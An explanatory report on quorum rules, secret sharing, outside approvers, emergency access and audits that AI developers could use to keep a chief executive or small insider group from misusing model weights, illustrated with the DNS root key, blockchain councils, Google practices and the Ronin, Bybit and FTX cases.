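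Person 1's share shows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. The dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, so the share makes no secret more likely than another. The same is true of the other two shares. More computing power doesn't help, because a single share contains no information about the secret.

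A real key might have 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ values, so the modulus would be a prime number larger than that. To require *k* people instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has *k* − 1 random coefficients. Any *k* points determine the curve, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about the key.

### Requiring both a company quorum and an outside quorum

Suppose five company employees and three outsiders hold shares of one key, and any five of the eight can recover it. One of the 56 possible groups of five consists entirely of employees, so a chief executive who can sway all five employees can get the key without the outsiders' consent.

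To fix this, the dealer splits the key into two parts before sharing it. The dealer picks a random company part, say 4, and sets the outside part to 3, so that the two add up to the secret, 7. The dealer shares the 4 among the five employees so that any three can recover it, and separately shares the 3 among the outsiders so that any two can. If all five employees combine their shares, they learn that the company part is 4, but the outside part could still be any number from 0 to 10, and so could the secret.

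There are now 10 × 3 = 30 minimal coalitions, each with three employees and two outsiders. Two outsiders can block the unsealing, and so can three employees. The company could keep its existing mixed quorum by dividing its own part further, into one piece each for research, security and safety.

Anyone who sees the whole key while the dealer is creating it, or while people are combining their shares, can copy it and never need the shares again. Both steps should therefore happen inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it, while representatives of both sides watch.

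Key shares control only whether a stored copy of the weights can be decrypted. To answer customers' questions, a developer has to keep the decrypted weights loaded on its chips. Someone who controls those machines may be able to copy the weights or run them for another purpose without any shares. A model in training is also unencrypted until the company encrypts it, and fine-tuning a working copy can produce a new version that the shares don't protect. So this method suits backups, retired models and finished but unreleased versions. For a model in daily use, the company needs to control who can start jobs and move data, perhaps with a cloud provider enforcing some of those controls.

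### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that the system's answer is genuine, and the chain of checks leads back to a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the key and to stay while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations and may not have ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, a company that helps run the root. The officers cannot act alone, because two other people open the safes that contain the hardware and the officers' smartcards, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

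Seven other outsiders hold shares of another key that protects the backups, and any five of them can recover that key together. The operator keeps the encrypted backups, so restoring the root key from them requires both the operator and five of these outsiders. Every year the seven must prove they still have their shares.

Seven officers serve at each of two sites. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the seven at each site come from seven different countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka at one and Tanzania, Iceland and Brazil at the other. Candidates apply by submitting a statement of interest, and twelve people are available as backups. Some representatives have served since 2010, so volunteers can evidently sustain such an arrangement for many years. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one representative describes the officers as witnesses whose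 presence helps the public trust the system.

The officers may be better described as witnesses. Their smartcards stay in the operator's own building, in safe deposit boxes that only open with the officers' keys unless someone breaks them open, and the policy sets every card's PIN to "11223344". An operator willing to break open three boxes would have what it needed to activate the hardware, so the main protection the officers provide is that a break-in would be hard to hide. The backup shares offer stronger protection because the shareholders keep them. The policy also calls for emergency procedures in case too few representatives can attend, and a committee can approve deviations from the policy. A reviewer would have to list the coalitions for those routes separately.

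An AI developer would find its own version harder to run. The root operator must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and one ceremony can produce signatures that last for months, but researchers may need a model the next day. The root key can also be used without leaving its module, which releases only short signatures that anyone can inspect, whereas weights are of little use until they leave storage and reach the chips. Finally, the operator has little to gain from misusing the root key, while a chief executive might gain a great deal from an unguarded model.

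### Blockchain security councils

Many rollups have a security council that can change the network's code in an emergency. The *Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives Arbitrum, one of the largest networks, a council of twelve, nine of whom must approve any action. Owners of Arbitrum's token elect six of the members each year. The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three members on the council, since four could block every action.

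Removing a member early requires either the votes of nine members or five-to-one support from token holders in a vote where at least a tenth of eligible tokens take part. No company executive can do it alone. But the Arbitrum Foundation screens the candidates and can revise its compliance policy before each election. A chief executive with a similar power could keep out inconvenient candidates without removing any members.

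L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's operator cannot count on any council member to sign automatically, and that members often debate proposals at length. Almost all have the skill to check proposals with their own tools. On the council of another network, Scroll, members once found a permission error that the team then had to fix. L2BEAT sits on at least one of these councils, so it is well informed but not neutral.

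Checking takes time. L2BEAT puts the average action at 24 hours or more. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an upgrade that took Arbitrum's council about two hours. Another upgrade, in May 2026, took about 66 hours. An AI developer shouldn't need an outsider's permission to shut down a dangerous model, so these delays would affect only the actions it wants to make difficult.

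#### How many members should be outsiders?

A council needs at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75% to qualify for L2BEAT's middle security rating. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all signatures that one entity controls as a single participant, then calculates the fewest entities that could reach the threshold. This number is the group count. If one firm held four of twelve seats and nine signatures were required, the firm and five other members could act, so the count would be six.

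Under the current rule, members should be "decentralized and diverse enough", possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, but there is no minimum number of outsiders. Base, the rollup of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes a stricter requirement that enough members come from outside the operator to block a decision.

Even the stricter version can be weak. On a council of twelve with a threshold of nine, four outsiders can block a request only if all four refuse. Suppose the chief executive controls the other eight members, and each outsider would approve an improper request with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With eight outsiders and four insiders, the chief executive would need five outsiders, and the chance of getting them is about 0.04%. These figures assume that the outsiders decide independently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder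 of Ethereum, warns in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) that council members could collude, or that the same attacker could coerce or hack them all, and that an outside blocking group is far from a perfect remedy.

#### A veto or a power to act

Arbitrum's council can take action as well as block it. In April 2026 it froze 30,765 ether (Ethereum's currency) that a thief had taken, by briefly changing the network's code so it could move the money without the thief's consent. Most people who replied to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved, but several asked what would stop nine people from using the same power in a less clear case. The council used its emergency powers again after a theft from the exchange Binance, recovering $30 million, as Brooks (2026) reported in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. Token holders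 then voted on whether to release the frozen funds, and the vote reached quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

A council that can act alone can also misuse its power. If an AI developer tried to protect its model weights from its chief executive by letting nine outsiders unseal them, those nine could take the weights themselves. The network Celo has a better design. Upgrading its contracts requires six of eight signatures from the company that develops it and six of eight from a community council, so neither side can act without the other. L2BEAT criticizes Celo because nobody elects the council and its members don't rotate on a fixed schedule, which shows that a good quorum rule can still depend on a weak method of selection.

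These councils have an advantage that an AI developer lacks. Computers all over the world run Ethereum and check the council's signatures, so a rollup company cannot quietly edit the check on its own servers. Users can also watch the changes and, when there is a waiting period, withdraw their money before one takes effect, whereas the public has no similar way to avoid the consequences of stolen weights.

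Insiders can sometimes remove an outside check altogether. The team that ran the Scroll network removed its council on its own, though L2BEAT thought the removal should have required a vote by token holders and a delay of at least 30 days. An AI developer should treat any change to the outsiders' rights as a protected action that needs their consent.

### Hold-up, confidentiality and money

An outsider with a veto can demand something in return for consent, which economists call hold-up. A cloud provider might hint that approvals would come faster if the developer signed a larger contract. Requiring consent from only two of three outsiders prevents any one of them from blocking an action, but it also gives the leader one fewer person to win over. The company can limit the veto to a few actions and require written reasons for a refusal. It should not treat a late answer as consent, since that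 would turn the veto into a delay. Naming substitutes in advance, as the root key's operator does, is safer.

If an outsider can stop something already running, putting an expiry date on the stop reduces their power to demand concessions for lifting it. On Optimism, the network behind OP Mainnet, the foundation can pause the system immediately. The pause expires after six months, and the foundation cannot impose another without the security council's approval.

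Outsiders also need to see enough of a request to judge it, but some of them may work for rivals. A key share reveals nothing about the weights, but the request might describe an unreleased model or a security flaw. The rollup Taiko encrypts its emergency proposals so that only council members can read them before they take effect. L2BEAT likes the idea but found the proposals hard to verify with the tools that members had. An AI developer could let an auditor inspect the full request on its premises and show a cloud provider only the fingerprint of the approved code, the computing limit and the end date. Any confidentiality agreement should leave outsiders free to tell the board and the other approvers that they refused, and why.

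Payment can undermine outside approvers' independence. Arbitrum's council members each receive $5,000 a month in the network's own token, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*, so they have a stake in its price. If an AI developer paid approvers in shares, they would lose money by refusing anything that investors wanted. A fixed fee is better, and a trustee should hold the whole term's pay from the start so that the leader cannot stop it after a refusal. The company should also bar approvers from taking a job or contract with it for some years after their term ends.

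Those rules suit individuals better than firms. An auditor that earns a large part of its income from one developer has reason to please the chief executive, regardless of its contract, so a trust should choose and pay the auditor. A cloud provider cannot give up its fees, because selling computing power is its business. If losing the developer's business would seriously hurt the provider, the reviewer should put the provider in the chief executive's dependence group and also require another outsider's consent.

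## What wide approval costs in speed, and how to reduce it

If the research, security and safety teams and an outsider must all agree before anyone runs an unguarded model, the work can be held up when just one approver is asleep, on holiday or busy. Naming spare approvers reduces delays, but it also gives a plotter more people to approach.

### Planning for absent approvers

Li and colleagues studied this problem after Hurricane Katrina, asking what permissions an organisation's staff would need if a disaster kept some of them from work. They proposed the resiliency policy, which in its simplest form requires that a task can still be done when any s people are absent. In the full version, rp(P,s,d,t), the remaining people must be able to form d separate teams of at most t members, with each team holding every permission in the set P. An approval needs only one team, which can be any size.

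A company satisfies the simple form if at least s + 1 people hold each permission, because at least one holder remains when any s people are absent. An absence blocks work just as a refusal does, so if blocking approval takes at least k refusals, approval is still possible with any k − 1 people absent. A rule that requires one approval from each of three three-person lines therefore works with any two people absent, while a flat rule that requires approval from any three of the nine people works with any six absent.

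A company could satisfy any resiliency policy by giving everyone every permission, but then anyone could act alone. Li and colleagues therefore combine resiliency with static separation of duty (ssod). Their resilient separation of duty policy, written resod(P,k,s), requires that the task take at least k people and still be possible when any s people are away.

The paper proves that a company can satisfy this policy exactly when P contains at least k permissions. With fewer, the company cannot satisfy even ssod. With k or more, it can give each permission to s + 1 people and let nobody hold more than one. To hold every permission, a group then needs a different person for each one, so at least k people. Every permission also still has a holder when s people are absent.

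The number of absences therefore affects how many people the company needs, but not whether the policy is possible. With three permissions, a minimum of three people and two tolerated absences, the construction takes 3 × 3 = 9 people. Li and colleagues show that nine is the fewest possible, because anybody who held two permissions could finish the task with one colleague.

Splitting the task more finely can reduce the number of people needed. Their results imply that five people would be enough if the same task had ten permissions. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the company gives each permission to a different trio. Any two people lack the permission held by the other three, and if any two are absent, every trio still has a member present. But any three of the five can now complete the task, so this is a flat quorum. With only three lines, at least two of the five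 must share a line, and those two plus a third person can complete the task. The five-person arrangement therefore satisfies resod(P,3,2) but still lets two department heads bypass the controls. A company that cares about dependence groups should give each line its own permission and put s + 1 approvers in it, even though this takes more people.

### What spare approvers buy and what they cost

Suppose the company can reach each approver with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If it names one approver in each of three lines, it can reach all three with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If it names three in each line, the probability that all three in a given line are out of reach is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The company can then reach at least one approver in every line with probability 0.992³, or 98%.

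Spare approvers also shorten the wait. Suppose each person's response time is exponential with a mean of 30 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the requester has already waited. Three named approvers who answer one after another take 90 minutes on average. If the company asks them all at once, the first reply comes after 10 minutes on average, the second 15 minutes later and the third 30 minutes after that, for a total of 55. With three people to ask in each line, each line's first reply takes 10 minutes on average instead of 30, so the whole request takes a third as long, about 18 minutes.

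Some requests would take much longer than average. With one named approver per line, one request in twenty would take more than two hours, even if the company asked everyone at once. With three per line, one in twenty would take more than about 41 minutes.

Letting any of several people approve for each line raises the chance of finding enough people willing to approve something improper. If each approver would comply with probability 0.1, independently, three named approvers would all comply with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. With three people per line, each line has a 27% chance of including someone willing, as calculated earlier, and there is about a 2% chance that all three lines do.

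| Approvers in each line | Every line reachable | Average wait, all asked at once | A willing coalition exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55 minutes | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 28 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 18 minutes | 2.0% |

A second approver in each line brings most of the gain in availability for about a third of the risk that comes with three.

In *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) make a similar calculation about accidents. They assume that each engineer with powerful access has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such mistake is then below 1.4% for a team of 14 and above 75% for 1,400 engineers. Requiring a quorum of three lines starts from a much lower risk than letting anyone act alone, but the risk grows proportionally faster as people join. When each person's chance of complying is very small, tripling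 the approvers in all three lines multiplies the risk by nearly 27.

The 2% figure assumes that a requester can ask all nine people and needs only one yes from each line. The company could instead count the first answer from each line, whether it is yes or no. If willing and unwilling approvers reply equally fast, the first answer in a line is a yes 10% of the time, the same as with a single approver. The chance of three improper approvals goes back to 0.1%, and the average wait stays at 18 minutes.

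A plotter could beat this rule by warning a willing approver to reply at once. To prevent that, the company could go back to one officer on duty in each line and have software pick a reachable person at random for each request. Availability stays at 98%, but the wait returns to about 55 minutes because only one person in each line can answer. The company could reasonably use this slower method for copying weights and the faster one for less dangerous requests.

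Absences can be correlated, as loyalties can. For example, three security approvers in one city sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays. If all the approvers in each line were unreachable at once one time in twenty, independently of the other lines, the 98% would fall to 84%. A fourth approver in the same office would hardly help, but moving one of the three to another time zone might help a lot.

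### Delay, staff time and urgent work

People who complain about slow approvals may mean any of several problems, which need different remedies. One is delay, the time a requester spends waiting. An 18-minute wait barely matters if a researcher asks the day before, but ten approvals in a row would take three hours out of a working day.

Reading requests takes up approvers' staff time. Fifty requests a day, each needing three people for ten minutes, would take 25 hours of work a day, or about three full-time employees. One request a week would take half an hour. Spare approvers can cut delay but increase staff time, since nine people may start reading a request that needs only three answers.

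The harm from delaying urgent work depends on what goes wrong in the meantime. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and nobody can start the repair without approval, an average wait of 55 minutes adds $55,000. The emergency may also stop the approval system from working. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses its own security products to control its engineers' access. Cloudflare explained in 2026 that an outage across its network can therefore take away the tools its engineers need to fix it. InfoQ (2026) reports that such circular dependencies had slowed the company's response to past outages. An approver who is normally reachable 80% of the time may also be unreachable during an emergency.

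Few protected actions at an AI developer are urgent in this sense. It is hard to think of an emergency that requires copying model weights to an outside computer within the hour. Changing access rights is more likely to be urgent, because an outage or an intruder may have locked out the people who need to respond.

### Evidence from software companies and banks

Under a Google rule that Czapiński and Wolafka presented, every change to live systems must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through audited break-glass access. To estimate the benefit, engineers decided which kinds of outage the rule might affect, studied a statistically relevant set of post-mortems (reports that teams write after something fails), and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were significantly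 larger than the cost of adopting it.

This estimate is encouraging, but it comes from people who were promoting the system and rests on judgements about what would have happened. It also covers the whole rule, and a second person's approval is only one part of that. It counts fewer accidents as the benefit, so it would leave out any protection against plots. The talk gives no figure for how long engineers wait.

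In a case study by Google, an engineer who wants to run a risky command sends it to an intermediary program called a safe proxy. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for approval from someone in a second group, runs the command and records the result. The drawbacks include maintenance, the danger that a failed proxy blocks everybody, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. In the example, the second group consists of the administrators' leads. Their approval is a sound check on a careless administrator, but it does little to restrain someone who commands both groups.

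According to Google (2024), by June 2024 nobody could gain access to its most critical services alone, even in an emergency, with one exception for lockouts. Much of the relief for engineers seems to come from needing approval less often. The proxies run harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a service uses, without anyone's approval. A security team also examines each grant of access to the most critical services, which is feasible because there are so few. The aim is to improve the tools so that nobody has to make the same request again.

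Google has a separate control that allows software to run in production only if another person has reviewed the code. The company says this control might slow the early stages of new systems and experiments without sensitive data, so some work always runs without it. Much of an AI developer's work is also experimental, but an experiment on a frontier model may involve the weights that the developer wants to protect.

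The best-known figures on the drawbacks of outside approval come from a survey. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) wrote the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* for DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. The report drew on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals, and grouped software teams by performance. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that this formal approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Their data instead supported the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which leads to more failures.

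We can't tell from the survey whether approvals caused the poor performance, since a company with frequent failures may add approvals in response. The survey also measured how well teams deliver software rather than security, and a board that never improves code might still stop a theft. Even so, the result is a good reason to avoid sending every change to three departments.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change instead, with automatic tests and limits. This is much faster and meets the usual legal requirement that somebody other than the author approve the change. But the author and the reviewer have the same boss, so they still count as one group. A developer could sensibly follow DORA's advice for ordinary code but not for the few actions that a leader might abuse.

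Part of the burden may come from confusion. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to belong to the best-performing group. Without removing any approvals, a company can reduce confusion by publishing who approves what and how long they usually take.

Evidence from British finance suggests that approval can be slow without being thorough. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms change their technology and found that failed changes accounted for a quarter of all high-severity incidents. The law firm HSF Kramer (2021) reports that change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed in 2019, and that some boards had never rejected one. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, says the FCA saw a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

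A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because staff may withdraw or improve weak proposals before the board sees them. But a board that has never refused anything gives little evidence that it is independent, and its reviews still take up members' time and make everyone else wait.

### Making fewer and smaller requests

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. One possible scheme for an AI developer that reserves wide approval for a few actions would be:

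| Work | Approval before it starts | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading how much compute a job uses | None | Automatic log |
| Routine changes to code | One colleague | Review of a sample |
| A series of unguarded tests within fixed limits | One person from each line, once for the series | Review when the series ends |
| Changing who may approve | One person from each line, then an announced wait | Fresh list of coalitions |
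| Copying weights to an outside computer | One person from each line and the outsiders | Comparison of fingerprints and destination |

The middle tier matters most for research. Forethought admits that improper attempts to build an unguarded model are hard to tell from legitimate safety research, since both involve much the same work. It suggests allowing such dual-use work by default, then reviewing the logs against each person's official duties. Alternatively, companies could train their models to refuse to help with this work unless several people sign off.

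Forethought's idea of requiring more sign-offs for compute-heavy projects is convenient because software can enforce a compute limit. DORA describes a similar control that stops developers from making a change, even with a colleague's approval, if it would raise computing costs above a set amount. But someone could split a large job into many small ones, so the limit should apply to each person's or project's monthly total. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards might also take much less compute than training it did, so a developer that relied on compute alone could exempt this kind of dangerous job from the extra sign-offs.

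Approving a bounded series of jobs in advance can save much more time than speeding up each request. Suppose an evaluation team needs 40 unguarded runs over two weeks. If each run needed three approvals, approvers would have to make 120 decisions. Approving the whole series at once would take only three, each probably more careful. The approvers would name the model, the people, the machines, the total compute and the end date, and the software would stop any job outside those limits. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2021) notes that, in its review, the FCA also favoured automating approval of smaller operational changes.

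Advance approval gives power to whoever can act within the limits. If any two members of the evaluation team can start a run, every such pair is a coalition for the runs that the limits allow. The reviewer should include these pairs in the list of coalitions until the approval expires. The approvers also have to rule out uses they would refuse if they saw each request, such as sending the model's output to a machine outside the company. If they can't write such limits, they shouldn't approve the series.

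### A public wait instead of some approvals

A company could replace some of the approvals with an announced waiting period for work that people can plan. A researcher who wanted a large block of compute might need one approval from another line, followed by three days in which anyone in the company could see the request and any line could stop it. Only one approver would have to read the request, and a researcher who planned ahead would lose no time.

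The wait gives many people a chance to notice something odd. If 200 employees could see the notice and each independently had a 1% chance of spotting a problem and objecting, the chance that at least one would object would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The true figure could be far lower, because employees may all fear the same executive or assume somebody else is checking.

Silence counts as agreement here, as it does with an outsider's right to delay, so this method suits only actions the company can reverse. For copying weights, a waiting period can be an extra safeguard but shouldn't replace anyone's consent. Waiting is also useless in an emergency, and people facing an emergency will look for a way around it.

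### Letting few people stop a system and requiring many to start it

Many emergencies call for stopping something. If one engineer can halt a model that is attacking another company's computers, the wide quorum causes no delay at the most dangerous moment. The engineer's company then needs several approvals only to restart the model.

Software companies already build emergency stops. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends having a "Big Red Button". Czapiński and Wolafka describe a central safety check that can freeze changes across all of Google's live systems during an outage. An AI developer could give every approver and on-call engineer the power to halt unguarded runs and outgoing transfers of weights.

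People will sometimes press the button needlessly. If nine people have it and each presses it needlessly once every hundred months on average, the company should expect a needless stop about every eleven months. That may be acceptable for research runs but not for a service that hospitals depend on. For such a service, the stop could expire after a few hours unless someone from another line confirmed it, while a ban on moving weights could stay in force until the full quorum lifted it.

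The company must also define a stop carefully, because shutting down the monitoring system or the approval software stops a program but removes a control. The rule should cover only changes that make the protected action harder to carry out. If the approval software fails, the weights should stay sealed and outgoing transfers blocked. Otherwise a plotter could turn off the software and start the action without anyone's approval.

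### Choosing who may break the glass

Some emergencies require more access, so a company has to decide who may use it, for how long, and who will be told. Each choice changes which coalitions can bypass the controls, as H's emergency rights did in the earlier example.

Barrett and colleagues advise companies to limit break-glass (emergency) access mainly to the engineers responsible for keeping services running, and to test it regularly. When it bypasses the normal checks on users and devices, they would allow it only from particular rooms with extra physical security. Cloudflare found that it had restricted its own emergency access too much, because only a handful of people could use it and it gave them few tools. The company has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff.

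Opening emergency access to more people is reasonable when the danger is a network failure, but risky when the access can also release weights. Suppose 20 engineers could each use it alone, and each would independently comply with an improper request with probability 0.1. There would be an 88% chance that at least one would comply. Requiring two engineers from different lines, with ten eligible in each, would still leave a 42% chance of finding a willing pair.

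The company would do better to limit what the emergency access allows. Engineers could restart services, restore the network and repair the approval system, but could not decrypt weights or turn off a model's safeguards. Narrow emergency commands are also easier to audit. Barrett and colleagues warn that a record that someone opened a general-purpose session shows little about what they did, and that a skilled insider can evade many of the tools that record such sessions.

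Even with these limits, the company needs a way in when everybody is locked out. Google lets someone act alone on production machines only in this situation. It keeps the necessary keys offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. An AI developer worried about its chief executive could let an outsider hold one of two such keys, though it would need a substitute in case that person was unavailable.

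A time limit stops emergency access from becoming permanent. Google's ordinary temporary grants usually last less than a day. A developer might allow four hours and require a different person to approve any extension, so nobody could renew their own access. The limit does little to stop someone who can do permanent damage in a few minutes, which is another reason to exclude model weights from emergency access.

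An alert should go out as soon as somebody uses the access. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest that when the approval service is down, a request to act alone should probably alert the security staff. For a company guarding against its chief executive, the alert should also reach every line's approvers and at least one outsider. If it goes only to people who report to the chief executive, the chief executive could silence them all with one instruction.

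Google usually has each team review its own emergency access afterward, for example at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues think teammates are good at noticing when someone keeps opening an unusual resource without needing it. Frequent use is also a sign that the company's normal tools are missing something. But teammates share a boss, so someone outside their reporting line should review any emergency access that involved approval rights.

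### When friction leads people to avoid the controls

A control that makes legitimate work too hard gives honest people a reason to bypass it. Barrett and colleagues warn that if a company has no proper place for engineers to test their software, "they'll test in production, circumventing the controls you put in place". Barrett and colleagues also say that break-glass use can become routine if a company's culture doesn't treat it as exceptional. An engineer who has used it every week to save time may not hesitate when a manager suggests using it for something worse.

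They give the example of secure computers. To protect against hackers, a company can give staff one machine for email and another for sensitive work. In Google's experience, people wanted much the same features on both, and the arrangement was expensive and hard to sustain. Once managers stopped thinking about the threat, staff had less incentive to maintain the arrangement.

These accounts come from experienced engineers, but they contain no estimate of how often extra friction causes people to break the rules. Some friction can also be useful. Cutting the time an approver spends reading a request from ten minutes to ten seconds would speed up approval but remove most of the protection. A company should instead reduce the number of requests or the time each one waits for an approver, and leave approvers enough time to read.

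Forethought points out that burdensome safeguards are easier to remove, so a chief executive who wanted to end a quorum rule could deliberately slow approvals and then blame the rule for the delays. The executive might leave approvers' posts empty or flood the approvers with trivial requests. DORA recommends measuring how long changes wait for outside approval. If the company sends the board that figure along with the number of requests and vacant posts, directors can see whether the rule itself or somebody's interference is causing the delays.

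## Checking whether the real coalition is smaller than the stated one

A written quorum rule states how many people an action should need. The real number may be lower, because people lend their permissions to colleagues, share accounts and keep access they no longer use. An assessor, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, can calculate the real number from the permissions in force and compare it with the rule.

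### From the written rule to the real minimum

The assessor checks one protected action at a time. Suppose the action is copying a finished model's weights to an outside computer, and the written rule requires one approval each from research, security and safety, plus one from an outsider. On paper, the four approvers belong to four dependence groups. But if the chief executive is trying to bypass the rule, the three employees count as one group, because the chief executive can dismiss them all. The outsider, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, is the second group.

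Next, the assessor should export the permissions from the systems that enforce them, because a policy document or organisation chart shows only what people intended. The export should include permissions held by vendors, AI agents and accounts that belong to programs. Somebody outside the administrators' reporting line should watch the export, since an administrator could leave out an entry.

For each permission, the assessor asks who can use it, who has lent it to someone else, and who can reset the password that protects it. Suppose the safety approver went on leave last winter and let a research manager approve in their place, and nobody ended the arrangement afterward. The software requires a different account for each approval, but it records a delegated approval under the safety approver's name, so the manager can give two approvals. The security team also shares one account for night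 duty, and a researcher who used to work in security still knows the password.

The assessor next examines emergency and administrative paths. After an outage, two infrastructure engineers can restore a backup of the weights to any machine without approval. An administrator can edit the approval software, which is the only thing enforcing the outsider's consent. The assessor then recomputes the minimal coalitions, as in the earlier examples, and marks each member's dependence group.

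| Paths included so far | Smallest coalition | Group count for department heads | Group count for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Plus the old delegation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plus the shared account | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Plus the emergency restore | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus the administrator | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ending the delegation and changing the password would be the easiest fixes, but neither would raise the minimum coalition size until the company had dealt with the administrator and the emergency restore.

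The assessor should also compare records of past access with records of approval. If the storage system recorded twelve copies of the weights last year and the approval system recorded eleven requests, someone made a copy without requesting approval, by a path that may be missing from the list. Another useful test is to have two authorised people try to copy a harmless file with one approval missing, to check whether the system enforces the company's written rule.

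### Ronin: five signatures from one company

Ronin is a blockchain network for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a "bridge", and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022, thieves forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with heavy traffic, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. When thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems the following March, they could get signatures from all five validators.

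Sky Mavis needed only one partner to reach five of the nine validators before the delegation, and none after it, so the number of groups required fell from at most two to one. The rule looked harder to defeat because there are 126 ways to choose five validators from nine. An assessor could have found the problem by listing every party able to make each validator sign, since Sky Mavis would have appeared for five of them.

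The small number of validators, which Ronin blamed soon after the theft, is only part of the explanation, because extra validators improve security only if other people control them.

Ronin also raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. Under the new rule, the thieves in March would have needed three more validators. But any two validators can now stop withdrawals by failing or refusing to sign, whereas before it took five. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five to cope with some validators that kept falling behind the rest of the network.

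Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days. The company admitted in *Back to Building* that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and it investigated only after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Checking the bridge's balance against genuine withdrawals every day would have exposed the theft much sooner, though it would not have prevented it.

### Bybit: three signers and one screen

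In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to sign the kind of transfer the thieves exploited, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Zhou approved what looked like a routine movement between accounts, and half an hour later the chief financial officer called to say that the ether was gone.

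Bybit's signers used software from a supplier called Safe. Hackers had taken over a Safe developer's access and, as Communications of the ACM explains, altered the page where the signers approved transactions. The page showed the destination they expected. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered code affected only Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing unusual.

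Bybit (2025) announced that two outside forensic firms had found no sign that Bybit's own systems had been compromised. Bybit had an interest in publicising this, but if the finding is correct, an assessor who examined only Bybit's permissions would have found three signers and no way to bypass them.

The signers no longer had independent sources of information. If three approvers each check a false request independently and have a 50% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three instead read the same convincing page and check nothing else, the chance that any of them notices is close to zero. Anyone who can change that page therefore belongs on the list as a coalition of one, even if they can't approve requests themselves.

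Approvers should receive the same request but not all read it through the same software. Each reporting line could work out the fingerprint of the file and its destination with its own tool and machine, then compare results with the others before approving. An assessor can test this by sending a harmless request whose displayed text differs from its contents and counting how many approvers notice.

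### FTX: an exemption for the owner's firm

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was the exchange's largest customer. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American market regulator, sued him and both companies. According to its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), FTX's code automatically sold the holdings of customers who had taken on too much risk, but exempted Alameda. Alameda could also withdraw assets it did not have. When Alameda once reached its borrowing limit, Bankman-Fried had executives raise the limit to a level it was unlikely ever to exceed.

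The CFTC later resolved its case against FTX through a consent order (CFTC 2024), and testimony at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial supports the main allegations. FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, Gary Wang, told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" into the code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Judge Parker (2026) recounts this testimony in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeal ruling that upheld the conviction.

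The CFTC complaint quotes an August 2021 policy of an FTX affiliate in the Bahamas that required two signatories for every customer account, either two directors or a director and a senior manager. But the CFTC alleged that some customers were still sending their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda owned. Even if everyone had followed the policy, it could not have protected those deposits, because they never reached the accounts it covered.

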